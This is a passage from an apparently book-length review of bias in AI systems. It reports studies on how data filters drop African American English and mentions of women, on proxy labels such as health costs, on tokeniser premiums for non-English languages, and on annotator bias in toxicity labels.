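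Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 in AAE, and the rest are White-aligned. At those rates, 580 AAE documents and 92,862 others survive, so AAE falls from 1 percent of the corpus to about 0.62 percent. More generally, if a group starts with a share *p*, and the filter keeps a fraction *k* of its documents and a fraction *m* of everyone else's, the new share is

*pk* / [ *pk* + (1 − *p*)*m* ]

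For a small group, this is close to *p* multiplied by *k*/*m*, so the effects of successive filters compound. A second, independent filter with the same rates would reduce AAE to about 0.38 percent. Real filters overlap in what they flag, so the second would probably remove less.

The model classified 97.8 percent of documents in the finished C4 as White-aligned English and 0.07 percent as AAE. A later count with the same model put AAE at 0.11 percent before the blocklist was applied, so AAE was already rare before the blocklist removed more of it. The language filter may also have removed some AAE. It kept only documents with at least a 99 percent probability of being English. Dodge and colleagues compared two versions of C4 that had both already passed this filter, so their comparison doesn't measure how much AAE the filter removed.

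Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists. People can be hateful without using any banned word, and a slur that a group has reclaimed means something different when a member of that group uses it.

### Whose websites the other filters drop

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used websites' "about" pages, where owners describe themselves, to find out whose writing the quality and language filters remove. They collected 10.3 million of these pages from Common Crawl and extracted each site's topic and location, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the person's occupation or other social role. They then took another page from each site and ran ten filters on it: five quality models, one set of rules about form, and four language identifiers.

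The study simulated two policies for most of the models, deleting the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring 10 percent. A filter that ignored topic and occupation would delete about 10 percent of every group's pages under the first policy and keep about 10 percent under the second. Under the first policy, a classifier modelled on the one used for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, deleted 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 23 percent of estate agents'. Under the second, it kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43 percent of game developers' pages. One trained on Wikipedia deleted about a fifth of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma" or "mama".

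Lucy and colleagues concluded that some quality classifiers act as topic filters. Wikipedia has many articles about universities and composers and few pages that advertise cleaning services, so a classifier trained on it scores the first kind of page higher. This matters more because topics are related to social position. All five quality models gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

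The researchers had also predicted that filters would favour organisations, which can pay for editing, but nearly all of the filters favoured individuals, even among sites on the same topic. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Wealth may still matter within a country. Lucy and colleagues cite earlier research on high school newspapers, in which the type of quality filter used for GPT-3 gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, reports that filtering pipelines also remove minority dialects and languages with little online text, partly because language identifiers are unreliable for them.

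The language identifiers gave pages from Asia the lowest scores. One identifier was 2.4 times as likely to delete a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of the gap, since 29.2 percent of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring cluster about products and equipment, but Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent after the researchers controlled for topic and length. In some cases, the program mistook English text full of local names for another language. Other pages actually mixed languages or included translations.

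These results cover only sites with an "about" page that had already passed a lenient test for English. The researchers left out race and gender because people seldom state them on such pages. They also tested each filter alone, whereas developers use several in sequence.

### African American English in twelve corpora

C4 is only one corpus, and its blocklist is a crude filter by current standards. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched twelve open corpora for AAE, which they call African American Language, using the same tweet-based model as Dodge and colleagues. The share of documents in AAE ranged from 0.007 percent in RedPajama to 0.18 percent in a lightly filtered successor to it. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text that the researchers used as a baseline, had 0.0009 percent, or about one document in 110,000.

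They also asked three native speakers of AAE, all with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, to read about a thousand of the texts that the model had picked out of C4. The annotators found features of AAE in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the model had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in just 23 percent of those it had scored at 0.9 or more, so its highest scores were the least reliable. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, whose names resemble the vocabulary of the tweets the model was trained on, and one text was in Hawaiian Creole.

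These errors also affect the earlier figures. The 42 percent removal rate in C4 applies to documents that the model labelled as AAE, including keyword lists and rap lyrics, which may contain more banned words than ordinary AAE does. The exact percentage is therefore much less certain than the finding that the blocklist removed AAE disproportionately. The annotators found AAE more often in the documents that the blocklist had deleted than in those it had kept, and a separate program that detects grammar found every AAE feature it looked for less often after the blocklist was applied. The largest change was in sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "he running", which had been the most common feature before filtering.

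The African American English (AAE) that survives filtering is also a poor sample of how people speak. The annotators thought 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They thought most of these were machine-generated, and the rest included social media posts by companies imitating AAE and forum posts by users exaggerating it. At least 12 percent of the documents labelled as AAE in C4 shared a string of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which do not reflect how most people talk to an assistant.

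The annotators also rated 28.9 percent of the remaining texts as inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5 percent as stereotyped. These two figures deserve little weight because the three annotators agreed only slightly more than chance about appropriateness (Cohen's kappa of 0.188, where 0 is chance agreement) and no more than chance about stereotyping (−0.021).

Finally, Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, and both older and newer kinds of quality model. Thirteen gave lower average scores to texts labelled as AAE than to texts labelled as White-aligned, so they are more likely to drop AAE. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. The test used AAE texts that the tweet-based model had scored at 0.8 or more, and the annotators had found many errors in that range in C4. Some of the 13 filters may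 therefore have been justifiably giving low scores to keyword lists and lyrics.

A second test used more reliable material: transcribed conversations, lyrics and tweets. Most filters scored the conversations highest, which is reassuring for everyday AAE. But the test had no White-aligned conversations for comparison, and few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

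### Mentions of women and men

Filters can also remove text about certain groups of people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and matched the names in them to entries in Wikidata, a public database. They then grouped the people they found by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" covers people born in formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that seven filters removed.

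| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
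| Quality, based on Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed a higher proportion of mentions of women than of men, although the gap was negligible for Perspective, a classifier from Google. In these samples, those filters barely changed women's share of all mentions. The two quality filters removed a higher proportion of mentions of men, and their effects were much larger. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the C4 blocklist alone would lower that to 21.2 percent, while the quality filter based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7 percent.

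The overall share can hide what happens to particular women. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not one of the group's five most common in the samples. The occupations removed among men were close to those in the original text. A developer might have good reason to delete most of the pornographic material, but the filters still affect some groups more than others.

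The filters also differ in what they count as harmful. The C4 blocklist mostly caught sexual words. The five most frequent matches for Hatebase included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to" and "of white", which are common in harmless prose. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Quality filters were a poor substitute for these filters. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and about nine in ten of those that the other filters marked as harmful.

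*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit, included people whom the text describes without naming. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the C4 blocklist had flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5 percent for cisgender people, and 61.4 percent of those that mentioned women, compared with 47.3 percent for men. Sexual vocabulary therefore played a larger part in the flagging of sentences about transgender people and women. These rates don't measure how often such sentences are flagged overall, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

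### When removal is a loss

Not every deletion harms the group concerned. Deas and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed many of the texts their annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. They also cite research in which African American users preferred a chatbot that answered in White-aligned English, so a model may need to understand AAE without producing it. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather keep their work out of training data.

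Stranisci and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences, decided whether to remove each one, and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might do. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters had flagged, including a sentence flagged by the Dolma toxicity classifier that explained how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. The students agreed with each other only moderately, however. The researchers had also chosen many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text could be much lower.

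The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as merchandise, and marked 22 similar ones to keep because sex workers would otherwise vanish from the text. The same kind of advertisement can demean a group and be one of the few places where the group appears. Better classifiers would not resolve this conflict, because someone still has to decide which consideration matters more, and the answer may depend on what the model is for.

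The case against the blocklist is stronger than the case against toxicity classifiers, because much of what the blocklist deletes is neither demeaning nor sexual. The evidence on toxicity classifiers is more mixed. They removed under 1 percent of mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, and whether that makes the finished model more or less prejudiced is a separate question from its effect on the corpus.

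### Alternatives to deletion

One alternative is to filter less. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models can apparently learn to separate useful text from junk and benefit from the extra material. They predict that the same could hold for a 240-trillion-token archive if training used around 10³⁰ operations, far more than any known training run has used. The study measured how well the models predicted mostly clean, educational English, and did not test for prejudice or performance on AAE.

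Developers of smaller models have a more practical reason to filter lightly: their languages have little text to spare. *DunbaaBERT* (2026), which presents a model for Urdu, kept its main web sources largely in their original form to preserve a range of subjects and styles, and accepted some noise.

Stranisci and Hardmeier describe three other approaches. The makers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, held events where language communities listed websites worth collecting. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development. The team behind Dolma kept its toxicity classifier but checked how it treated different dialects of English. Community lists take far more work, but they address the shortage of good sources that Deas and colleagues identified, which changing a filter cannot do. Tagging toxic text still depends on the same fallible classifiers,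 though a developer can correct a wrong tag without rebuilding the corpus.

Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers take the easier step of publishing each word list with figures for how often it flags text about different groups.

### What developers disclose

Few companies publish anything so detailed. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models to see how each team had filtered out harmful text. The earliest teams, such as Google's BERT team, relied on sources they trusted and did not filter for harm. A second group described their methods, and some released the data. More recent reports tend to give harm filtering only a sentence or two, and those for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention it.

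This has changed only slightly. The system card Anthropic published in June 2026 for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". It omits what the company classified, what examples its classifiers were trained on, and how much they removed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, three of them about how the company processes its data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

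The removal rates in these studies therefore come from open corpora and from filters that researchers could obtain or rebuild. The filters used for the leading commercial models may be better or worse.

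## How do the definitions written into rules, categories and labels carry prejudice?

Before a program can sort people or text, someone has to define the categories by deciding, for example, who counts as a parent, which patients are in need, or which comments are toxic. These decisions make up the encoding stage, and they can carry prejudice into a system even if its data are complete and its code has no errors.

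### Rules written in code

Friedman and colleagues cited the British Nationality Act program as a case of preexisting bias. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, described building it by translating much of the Act into Prolog, a programming language whose statements take the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and so on". Under the Act's first clause, for example, a person born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if their father or mother is British or settled in the country.

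The program first defined a parent with two rules: *z* was a parent of *x* if *z* was the mother of *x*, or if *z* was the father of *x*. This treated the sexes alike, but it was wrong because it left out section 50(9), which recognised fathers only of legitimate children. Adding that section made the program more accurate but also made it treat the sexes unequally. An unmarried British woman who had a child in London with a foreign visitor passed on her citizenship, while an unmarried British man in the same position did not, though a later marriage could make the child legitimate.

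The program was an experiment that Sergot and colleagues tried on a small number of real and hypothetical people. They never intended it to decide anyone's citizenship, but they still had to make decisions that the Act had left open. The Act gave no date on which an abandoned baby becomes a citizen, so they chose the day the baby was found. They left vague conditions undefined. The program could output that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, but an official would still have to judge his character, and any prejudice in that judgement would come from the official.

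People can at least read a rule that is written in code. In January 1984, Sergot and colleagues showed the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act. The team argued that drafters could use such programs to work out a law's consequences before it took effect.

At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, the prejudice came from past decisions, not a written law. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Franglen studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selectors' own. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

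The application form for St. George's Medical School had no question about race, so the school's screening program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. Two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986, and it published its findings in February 1988. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that four days later a minister told Parliament the school accepted the bias as proven and had revised its procedures.

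The editorial concluded that the program had added no new bias and merely reflected the selectors' own. Franglen measured success by how often the program agreed with the selectors, so it was almost bound to reproduce their bias. A program that ignored names would have agreed with them less often and looked worse. But the editorial's conclusion may be slightly too generous. Selectors probably varied in their prejudice, so an applicant might get a less prejudiced one, whereas the program, which was built partly for greater consistency, made the same deductions every time.

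St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools did. About 12 percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster. But the program also left evidence in the form of a list of deductions, which would not have existed at a school where people did all the screening.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Franglen's program predicted which applicants the selectors would choose, not which ones would make good doctors. Being a good doctor is what social scientists call a construct, a quality they care about but cannot observe directly. Developers have to choose a proxy for it, and that choice can disadvantage a group even if no rule mentions the group.

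Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied such a proxy in American medicine. Health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Many find these patients with a commercial algorithm that calculates a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra help automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

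The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its label, the quantity it learned to predict, was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. By that standard it was fair. A score *R* is calibrated for an outcome *Y* if people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group:

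E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

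All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to use because of difficulties with transport, work and childcare, and that mistrust and discrimination within medicine also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

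To estimate the proxy's effect on Black patients, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a working algorithm would need to predict.

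A more practical test was to train new algorithms the same way but on different labels. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
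| Avoidable cost | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the algorithms still identified expensive patients reasonably well. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. The inputs, the sample and the training method stayed the same, so the improvement came from the new definition.

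Doctors' choices made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent, and it would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The manufacturer had a reasonable case for using cost. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, insurers already had the figures, and an evaluation by the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes work by preventing medical crises, not by lowering all spending, and that they even increase spending on things like primary care. The new label is a proxy too. A chronic condition gets into the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less may still appear healthier than they are.

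### Why more records do not help

Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two equally large groups need extra care, but medical records capture 90 percent of that need in group A and only 60 percent in group B. Measured need is then 18 percent (0.20 × 0.90) in group A and 12 percent (0.20 × 0.60) in group B. A hospital that divides 1,500 places in proportion to measured need will give 900 to group A and 600 to group B, although an equal split would be right.

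More records of the same kind would not correct this, just as they would not correct the hiring model trained on biased ratings. With 1,000 people from group B, the estimate will usually fall within 2 percentage points of 12 percent, and with 100,000 people, within 0.2 points. Testing the model on fresh records won't reveal the error either, because a model that predicts 18 and 12 percent will match those records.

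The hospital could recover group B's true rate by dividing 0.12 by 0.60, but its records don't contain the 0.60. To find it, the hospital would have to measure need another way, for instance by examining a random sample of each group, including people who never see a doctor. The same is true of other proxies that depend on how closely institutions watch a group, such as arrests as a measure of crime.

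### Race and gender fields

Designers also decide what a system can record about people. The St George's program sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". It would probably have classed a Black applicant born in London with the surname Smith as "Caucasian", and it might have classed a white applicant with an unfamiliar surname as "non-Caucasian".

Careful researchers also have to fit people into fixed categories. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, and counted people as white only if they named no other race or ethnicity. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying people with several identities. A gender field with two options similarly forces non-binary people to choose a wrong answer or leave the field blank. A wrong answer looks like any other entry, so people who later check the records can't detect it.

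Removing such fields does not reliably prevent bias and can make it harder to detect. The health algorithm did not use race but was still biased, which Obermeyer and colleagues could discover only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. After the St George's inquiry, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. Without that question, nobody could compare the racial origins of a school's applicants with those of the students it admitted. The editorial called it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them, but comparing how often different groups are refused requires categories of some kind.

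### Languages that cost more tokens

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces called tokens, imposes categories on language. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats until its vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 tokens or more. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words that were rare in the sample stay split into several.

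Researchers measure the result with the token premium, the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English version needs. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) found a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu stood out for their poor tokenisation despite having very many speakers. One possible reason is that their speakers often write online in English to reach more readers.

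For *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Roy, Roy and Patel translated 120 short pieces of Python programming advice into five languages. The last column of the table shows how much English-equivalent text fits into GPT-4o's context window, the 128,000 tokens it can process at once.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Effective window in GPT-4o (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
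| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 | 89,148 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 | 81,967 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 | 74,461 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 | 61,121 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 53,951 |

Companies usually charge by the token, so a Yoruba speaker pays more than twice as much to send the same question. For short texts the extra cost is small. At GPT-4o's price in May 2026, it was 18 cents per thousand requests for Yoruba. The shorter effective context window may matter more, because a tutoring program will lose access to earlier parts of the lesson sooner. The Bengali and Hindi figures are the most reliable, since speakers reviewed those translations. The other three figures are based on machine translations that were lightly checked.

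*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured the premium on a legal text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, it was 6.8 for Amharic, 3.6 for Vietnamese and 3.1 for Yoruba. Yoruba's figure is higher than it was for the programming texts, probably because those texts kept terms such as "TypeError" in English. The premium for Amharic reached 10 with older tokenisers, so newer ones have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites measurements that show a penalty within Europe too, with about 1.2 tokens per word in English and 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. Câmara and Roy et al. both tested tokenisers from 2023 and 2024, and the latest models may do better.

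Câmara, who runs a company that develops language models, also tested a tokeniser built for Portuguese. It needed fewer tokens than any of the six international tokenisers for 11 of 13 Global South languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Guarani and Quechua. Shared Spanish and Portuguese spellings may explain part of this result. The tokeniser failed on other alphabets, replacing up to half of the text with a marker for unknown characters.

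The link between token counts and answer quality is less certain. Roy and colleagues did not test answers. *The Token Tax* (Lundin et al., 2025) found that models answered questions less accurately in 16 African languages than in English or French. The gap was narrower for models that reason at length before answering. Languages that need more tokens also tend to have less training text, and the study could not separate the two effects.

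Unequal amounts of text only partly explain the premiums. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that training tokenisers on parallel texts, with the same content in every language, did not meaningfully reduce the differences. They came largely from how a tokeniser's design interacts with features of each language. A Hindi letter, for instance, takes three bytes in the standard encoding, compared with one for an English letter. The engineers introduced this bias without prejudice, by choosing a method that suits some languages and disadvantages speakers of the others.

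### How annotators label African American English

Toxicity has no objective test, so developers rely on people's opinions. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the vocabulary model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

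The correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were unfair. The first collection came from searches for terms on a hate speech list, which would pick up AAE tweets that use reclaimed slurs. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and admitted that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3 percent against 87.5 percent. Annotators had labelled so many AAE tweets offensive that a classifier could match their labels most of the time by flagging nearly every AAE tweet. A developer who compared only the accuracy scores would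 have thought the classifier worked better for AAE.

The pattern also held in a set of tweets by users who had stated their own race, which avoids the dialect model's errors. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in all five datasets they tested. Even a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist at almost twice the rate of tweets in White-aligned English.

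Sap and colleagues used 1,351 tweets to test whether annotators' ignorance of dialect was part of the problem. A control group saw only the text. The researchers also told a second group each tweet's likely dialect, and instructed a third group to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of answers about AAE tweets that were a plain "yes".

| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
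|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether they found it offensive themselves. The tweets were the same in every condition, so part of the bias must come from how people read them. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have rated tweets as less offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that telling annotators an author's race can also reinforce their prejudices.

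### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Maarten Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied how annotators' beliefs relate to their ratings. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. One set of questions, the Modern Racism Scale, measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher on it were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (correlation −0.57) and slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (correlation 0.09).

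The first of these two findings is far stronger, although later summaries, including *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), put them side by side. Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about 33 percent of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1 percent for the AAE posts. In a larger set of 571 posts with fewer ratings each, conservative annotators rated AAE as more offensive and more racist, though these effects were also modest. Racist beliefs are therefore a good explanation of why annotators overlook anti-Black posts, but they explain little about why so many flag AAE.

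The researchers had expected white annotators to find AAE more offensive than Black annotators did, but they found no significant difference. There may be other good reasons to hire more Black annotators, but on this evidence a company can't count on that to correct the labels. Black Americans don't all speak AAE or think alike about it, and the researchers suggest recruiting people who speak or understand the dialect.

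They also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they called this part a pilot.

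### Instructions and majority votes

Annotators' opinions affect labels less when the instructions specify how to judge a post. Under a guideline to mark every post that contains a slur as toxic, annotators would mark reclaimed slurs too, but they wouldn't if the guideline were to mark only posts that insult their target. In the dialect experiment, answers also depended on the wording of the question. The same workers, looking at the same AAE tweets without any information on dialect, answered "yes" 42.5 percent of the time to one question and 26.9 percent of the time to the other. Either set of answers could be labeled "offensive" in a dataset, and a developer who downloaded it might never see the question the workers were asked.

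Detailed instructions don't guarantee fair labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* notes that several well-known datasets used long definitions of hate speech, and that some of their makers chose annotators for their liberal views. Researchers still found bias against African American English (AAE) in some of these datasets. People who rate chatbot answers during post-training also work from written guidelines, which don't guarantee fair ratings either.

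Developers usually collect several labels for each text and keep the most common one. This works well when there is a right answer and annotators make random mistakes, but badly when they disagree for a reason. Suppose 30 percent of annotators find a certain kind of post abusive because it is aimed at people like them. With five annotators chosen at random, the chance that at least three belong to this minority is about 16 percent. With 25 annotators, the chance that the minority outvotes the rest is less than 2 percent. Hiring more annotators makes the final label more consistent, but also makes it more certain that the view of the people targeted will disappear from the data.

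Annotators often disagree about labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree and modeling each group's perspective.

A simpler method is to train on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. If 30 percent call a post abusive, the model's target is 0.3 instead of 0, and it learns to predict 0.3 through the same penalty that teaches a language model how often "she" follows "nurse". This keeps the minority's view in the data, but the website still has to choose whether to remove every post that scores above 0.2 or only those above 0.5, and that choice determines whose opinion counts. The advantage is that the website's managers have to make the choice themselves and can change it without collecting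 new labels.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly give annotation work to language models, which are cheaper than people and can adopt a stated perspective on request. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can estimate a group's average opinion better than human annotators can, even those who belong to the group, and that the conditions for this are common in practice.

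A model can estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a few of the group's own members can, because small samples vary so much. Suppose 60 percent of a group would call a post offensive. A panel of three random members will typically miss that figure by about 28 percentage points, since √(0.6 × 0.4 / 3) ≈ 0.28. A model that always estimates 70 percent is wrong by 10 points, and the panel would need 24 members to do as well. Most datasets have between three and six annotators for each text, and few or none of them may come from the group concerned.

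Asking the model repeatedly, however, doesn't remove its error. A thousand of its answers will still average 70 percent, while answers from a thousand members of the group would average very close to 60. If the model learned about the group mainly from outsiders' writing, its error may reflect their prejudices. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) cites warnings from earlier research that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them. A developer would need a reasonably large human sample to find out how wrong the model is about each group, and would have to repeat the check for new topics.

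Amin and colleagues do not claim that models have lived experience, and they accept that some tasks still need human judgement. Their result also concerns group averages. An accurate estimate of what Black Americans, conservatives or teenagers think of a post does not determine whose view a moderation system should follow.

### When a definition is defensible

Designers have to define their terms somehow. A hospital with too few places must rank its patients, and a website must either remove a post or leave it up. If nobody writes the definition down, each doctor or moderator will apply their own, which outsiders will find harder to examine. A definition should therefore not be condemned just because people could dispute it.

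A definition is easier to defend if its makers have checked it, separately for each group, against other evidence of what they meant to measure. The label that used health care costs to measure health needs did well on the usual accuracy tests, but it failed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared it with diagnoses and laboratory results for Black and white patients. Such a comparison needs data that the system doesn't already use, which takes money and some knowledge of the field, but the manufacturer greatly reduced the bias with existing techniques.

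When people disagree about a concept itself, such as offensiveness, no outside evidence can settle the matter, so how the designers reached their definition matters more. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends that designers report who the annotators were and what they believed, and consult the people the system will affect. The Commission for Racial Equality similarly demanded of medical schools that everyone involved in selection find out what the program contains. At St George's, many of the staff did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

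A definition also has to suit the decision it is used for. An insurer's finance department could use the original health algorithm to forecast next year's spending without this fault, because the department wants to predict cost.

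## Does training only copy the bias in the data, or does it add to it?

In June 2020, someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces, and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The program relied on a collection of mainly white faces, and LeCun said that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, answered that dataset bias alone doesn't explain the harms these systems cause.

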